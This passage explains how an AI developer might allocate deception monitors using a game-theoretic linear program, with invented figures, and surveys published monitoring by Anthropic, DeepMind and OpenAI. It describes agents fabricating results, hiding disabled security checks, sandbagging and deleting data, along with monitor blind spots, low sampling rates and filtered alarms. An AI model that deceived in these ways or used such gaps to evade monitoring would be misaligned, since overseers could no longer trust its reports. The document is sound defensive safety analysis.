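The company then estimates how much harm each form of deception would do in each kind of work if nobody detected it. As at the airports, staff may find it easier to answer factual questions, such as how long a repair would take, than to give scores directly. All the numbers here are invented.

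| | Tasks per week | Fabrication | Omission | Underperformance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 6,000 | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| Research | 1,200 | 9 | 6 | 8 |
| Customer work | 9,800 | 7 | 5 | 1 |

The 8 for omission in coding might represent an agent that turns off a security check without mentioning it. The 9 for fabrication in research might represent an invented result that other staff build on.

### Setting thresholds and measuring the monitors

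The company has three checks:

- **Questioning** adds a follow-up question to the stored transcript and applies a probe to the model's answer.
- **The record check** has a language model compare the agent's report with the log of its actions.
- **The retest** has a second model repeat the task from the same starting point, and then compares the results.

For simplicity, we assume each check uses the same computing time. The company can run up to 5,500 checks a week, with at most one on each transcript.

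The company's reviewers can read 75 transcripts a week. They read 20 chosen at random, about 1,000 a year, to look for forms of deception that aren't on the list. That leaves time for 55 alarms. If real deceptions are rare, nearly all alarms are false, so the company can accept 55 false alarms from its 5,500 weekly checks, a false-positive rate of 1%. Pramod and colleagues also fixed the audit budget first, then looked for the thresholds that gave the highest detection rate within it. They allowed a false-positive rate of up to 10%, which would give this company up to 550 false alarms a week.

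The company then measures its detection rates at these thresholds on held-out cases, which nobody used to build or adjust the monitors. With 100 cases for each combination of work and form, the margin of error for a detection rate is up to about ten percentage points. The nine combinations therefore require about 900 cases. Suppose the rates are the same in all three kinds of work.

| | Fabrication | Omission | Underperformance |
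|---|---|---|---|
| Questioning | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| Record check | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| Retest | 20% | 0% | 50% |

### Solving the program

The company knows what kind of work each transcript contains, so it can set coverage separately for each kind, as Brown and colleagues did for categories of passenger. The linear program is otherwise the same as for any detection matrix, but all three kinds of work share the 5,500 checks. Covering a tenth of the coding tasks uses 600 checks, compared with 120 for a tenth of the research tasks.

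The best plan has a worst-case harm of exactly 6.

| | Coding | Research | Customer work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questioning | 0% | 33.3% | 20.4% |
| Record check | 41.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Retest | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| No check | 58.3% | 16.7% | 79.6% |
| Checks per week | 2,500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Expected harm from fabrication | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Expected harm from omission | 6 | 5.4 | 4.7 |
| Expected harm from underperformance | 3 | 6 | 1 |

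In research, for example, questioning and the retest together catch 0.333 × 70% + 0.5 × 20% = 33.3% of fabrications, which lowers the harm from 9 to 6. Research has the highest coverage but uses the fewest checks, because there is so little research to check. If the company instead checked the same share of every kind of work and used the three monitors equally often, the worst-case harm would be 7.74.

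This plan suits a model that deceives rarely and chooses when to do it. If a model deceived on every task, the company should minimise the week's total harm instead. Nearly all the checks would then go to customer work, where each check prevents slightly more harm than in coding, and omissions in coding would cause their full 8 units of harm.

### Changing one input

The next table shows the new best plan when a single number changes. The percentages are the shares of tasks that get any check.

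| Change | Coding | Research | Customer work | Worst-case harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.7% | 83.3% | 20.4% | 6 |
| Record check catches 80% of omissions | 34.2% | 89.6% | 24.2% | 5.81 |
| Customer tasks double, with no extra checks | 34.3% | 71.4% | 13.2% | 6.35 |
| Retest catches only 25% of underperformance | 34.0% | 100% | 12.9% | 6.37 |
| Underperformance in research does 20 units of harm | Not needed | 100% | Not needed | 10 |

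The company uses the record check only in coding, but improving it helps all three kinds of work because the company can then move some checks from coding to the other two.

With the weaker retest, 1,000 checks are left over. Every research transcript already has its one check, and more checks elsewhere wouldn't lower the worst case. Allowing a second check on some research transcripts could lower the worst-case harm to about 6.12, assuming the two checks' misses are independent.

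In the last row, changing the schedule would reduce harm very little. The retest already runs on every research task and still misses half the underperformance, which leaves 10 units of harm. No other form of deception causes more than 9 units, even when unchecked. The company needs a better test for underperformance, or has to stop relying on a single model's research.

### Running, testing and updating the schedule

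When an agent finishes a coding task, the company's software closes the log and draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below 0.417, the software runs the record check. After a research task, a number below 0.5 triggers a retest, and a number between 0.5 and 0.833 triggers questioning. A separate monitor checks every irreversible action before it takes effect.

Before relying on the plan, the company should have a team that knows the coverages try to produce deceptive transcripts that the monitors miss. If the team finds ways to underperform that the retest catches only 25% of the time, the existing plan allows 7 units of harm in research. Recalculating the plan lowers the worst case to the 6.37 in the table.

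Anthropic has used such a team on its own monitoring. Anthropic reports in an April 2026 risk update that a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the system and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. The monitor caught most groups of attacks that took moderate effort, but almost none of those that used the best strategy. An average detection rate over all the attacks would be a poor guide to how often the monitor would catch a model that had found that strategy.

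The company should add a column whenever reviewers find a new form of deception, and measure its monitors again whenever it changes the model, the agents' tools or the thresholds, even slightly. Anthropic admits that it regularly updates the filters that determine which alarms reach people, without evaluating how this affects the share of misconduct they catch.

The company may also have to adapt a monitor before using it in training. When Anthropic extended its real-time blocking monitor to training environments after the summer's incidents, it modified the monitor to avoid giving models an incentive to evade it.

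### Repeated attempts

A plan that catches only 20% of a model's deceptions can still be useful, because one catch may be enough to start an investigation. If the model makes ten attempts with independent chances of detection, the developer catches at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Under the invented company's plan, the chance of catching at least one of ten omissions in coding is 94%, and for ten fabrications in customer work it is 79%.

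The chances of catching each attempt are independent only if the monitor's misses are random. Suppose a monitor runs on 40% of transcripts and catches half of the fabrications in them, so that the overall rate is again 20%. If it misses the other half at random, the chance of at least one catch in ten attempts is the same 89%. But copies of one model may all word their fabrications in the same way, and a monitor's blind spots stay the same from one attempt to the next. If there is a 50% chance that the monitor always catches that wording and a 50% chance that it never does, the chance of at least one catch in ten attempts is only about 50%.

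Harm also accumulates before the developer first catches a deception. At a 20% detection rate, an average of four deceptions succeed before the first catch. For the invented company, they cause an average total of 24 units of harm for omissions in coding and 42 for fabrications in customer work. Underperformance in coding causes only 3 units each time, but the plan includes no checks for it, so it could continue indefinitely. A plan that gives every form some coverage can limit the average total to about 45 units in all nine cases. The worst single deception under this broader plan causes about 7.5 units of harm, compared with 6 under the original, but a developer who expects many small deceptions might prefer the broader plan.

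Further chances at detection don't help once an agent has done something irreversible. If an agent tries to destroy the only copy of a database, the developer has one chance to stop it, and a 20% detection rate leaves the agent an 80% chance of succeeding. The agent may never make a second attempt, and catching one wouldn't restore the data.

Anthropic uses the idea of repeated attempts in its April update, which covers Claude Mythos Preview. Suppose a model has many good opportunities to attack and attacks independently on each with the same probability. The chance that it attacks exactly once is at most about 37%, whatever that probability is, so it will more likely than not attack either never or at least twice.

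That calculation is correct, but there is also a 37% chance that the model never attacks, so if it does attack, there is a 58% chance that it attacks only once. If the model attacks less often, the developer is even less likely to get a second chance to catch it. The argument therefore depends heavily on a high detection rate for each attack, which Anthropic thinks it has for most kinds of misconduct by coding agents.

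In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi doubts a similar argument in Anthropic's August report, that a model would probably get caught at least once before it succeeded. Developers already detect and tolerate some misbehaviour, so they might not recognise the first sign of something worse. Repeated misbehaviour is also more likely to be caught only if someone looks for it. thezvi points out that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times in one evaluation, and that the company noticed only when it searched its records after the incident at OpenAI.

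### What AI companies have published about their monitoring

Anthropic's April update describes a monitor that reads only the model's outputs, including its reasoning, and passes whatever it flags to a second monitor that also reads the prompts. The first monitor flagged 96% of a set of sabotage attempts chosen for their stealth, 72% of artificial examples of misaligned reasoning, and 1.2% of ordinary internal traffic.

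Further filters then remove 95% of the second monitor's flags before people see the rest. To test these filters, Anthropic added five transcripts from an internal exercise to a day's traffic, and four of them reached the researchers. With only five cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 28% to over 99%. The monitors also flagged two real incidents in which Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs, but neither got past the filters, probably because the filters prioritise the most dangerous kinds of misconduct. A detection matrix should therefore record the share of cases that reach a person, which can be much lower than the share that a monitor flags.

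Anthropic's sampling rates vary with the type of traffic, as the invented company's coverages do. No AI developer appears to have published rates that it computed from a game. According to ai.rud.is, the summer's break-ins all happened in a category of traffic that Anthropic sampled at 0.2%. At that rate, a run of 100 requests has an 18% chance of at least one check, and a run of about 350 has an even chance. Anthropic also plans to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days, partly because it has caught some attacks only by comparing many requests over time. Customers whose current agreements require Anthropic to keep none of their data may object.

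Anthropic also acknowledges that its monitoring relies significantly on models not knowing its weak points, and it leaves the details out of the public version to keep them out of future training data. Unlike a minimax plan, this protection could fail if the details leaked.

Google DeepMind (2026) has built a prototype that reviews coding agents' work afterwards, sorts flagged events by type of threat and passes its findings to people. The company has analysed a million tasks and used the results to design a live monitor for Gemini Spark, one of its agents. DeepMind disclosed little about detection rates in Fortune, but its blog post says that most flagged events came from agents that misunderstood a request or were too eager to fulfil it. A developer who counted all these events as deception would badly overestimate how often its agents deceive, and might check the wrong work.

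According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, the company monitors all of Astra's external work that involves tools, using a system like its internal one. This takes significant computing power. Since all of this work is monitored, OpenAI still has to decide only where to set thresholds and which alarms people read. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra set off about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, another OpenAI model. Astra may behave better, but Transformer reports that Astra's reasoning is also much harder to monitor and that the model can control what it writes in it. The drop in flags could therefore partly reflect a lower detection rate.

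Anthropic claims high detection rates except for sandbagging, and OpenAI, quoted in Transformer, admits that it would probably fail to catch a model that sandbagged covertly. If the invented company's retest could not detect sandbagging either, underperformance in research would do its full 8 units of harm under any schedule. About 190 of the 5,500 weekly checks would then be enough to limit each other form of deception to at most 8 units of harm.
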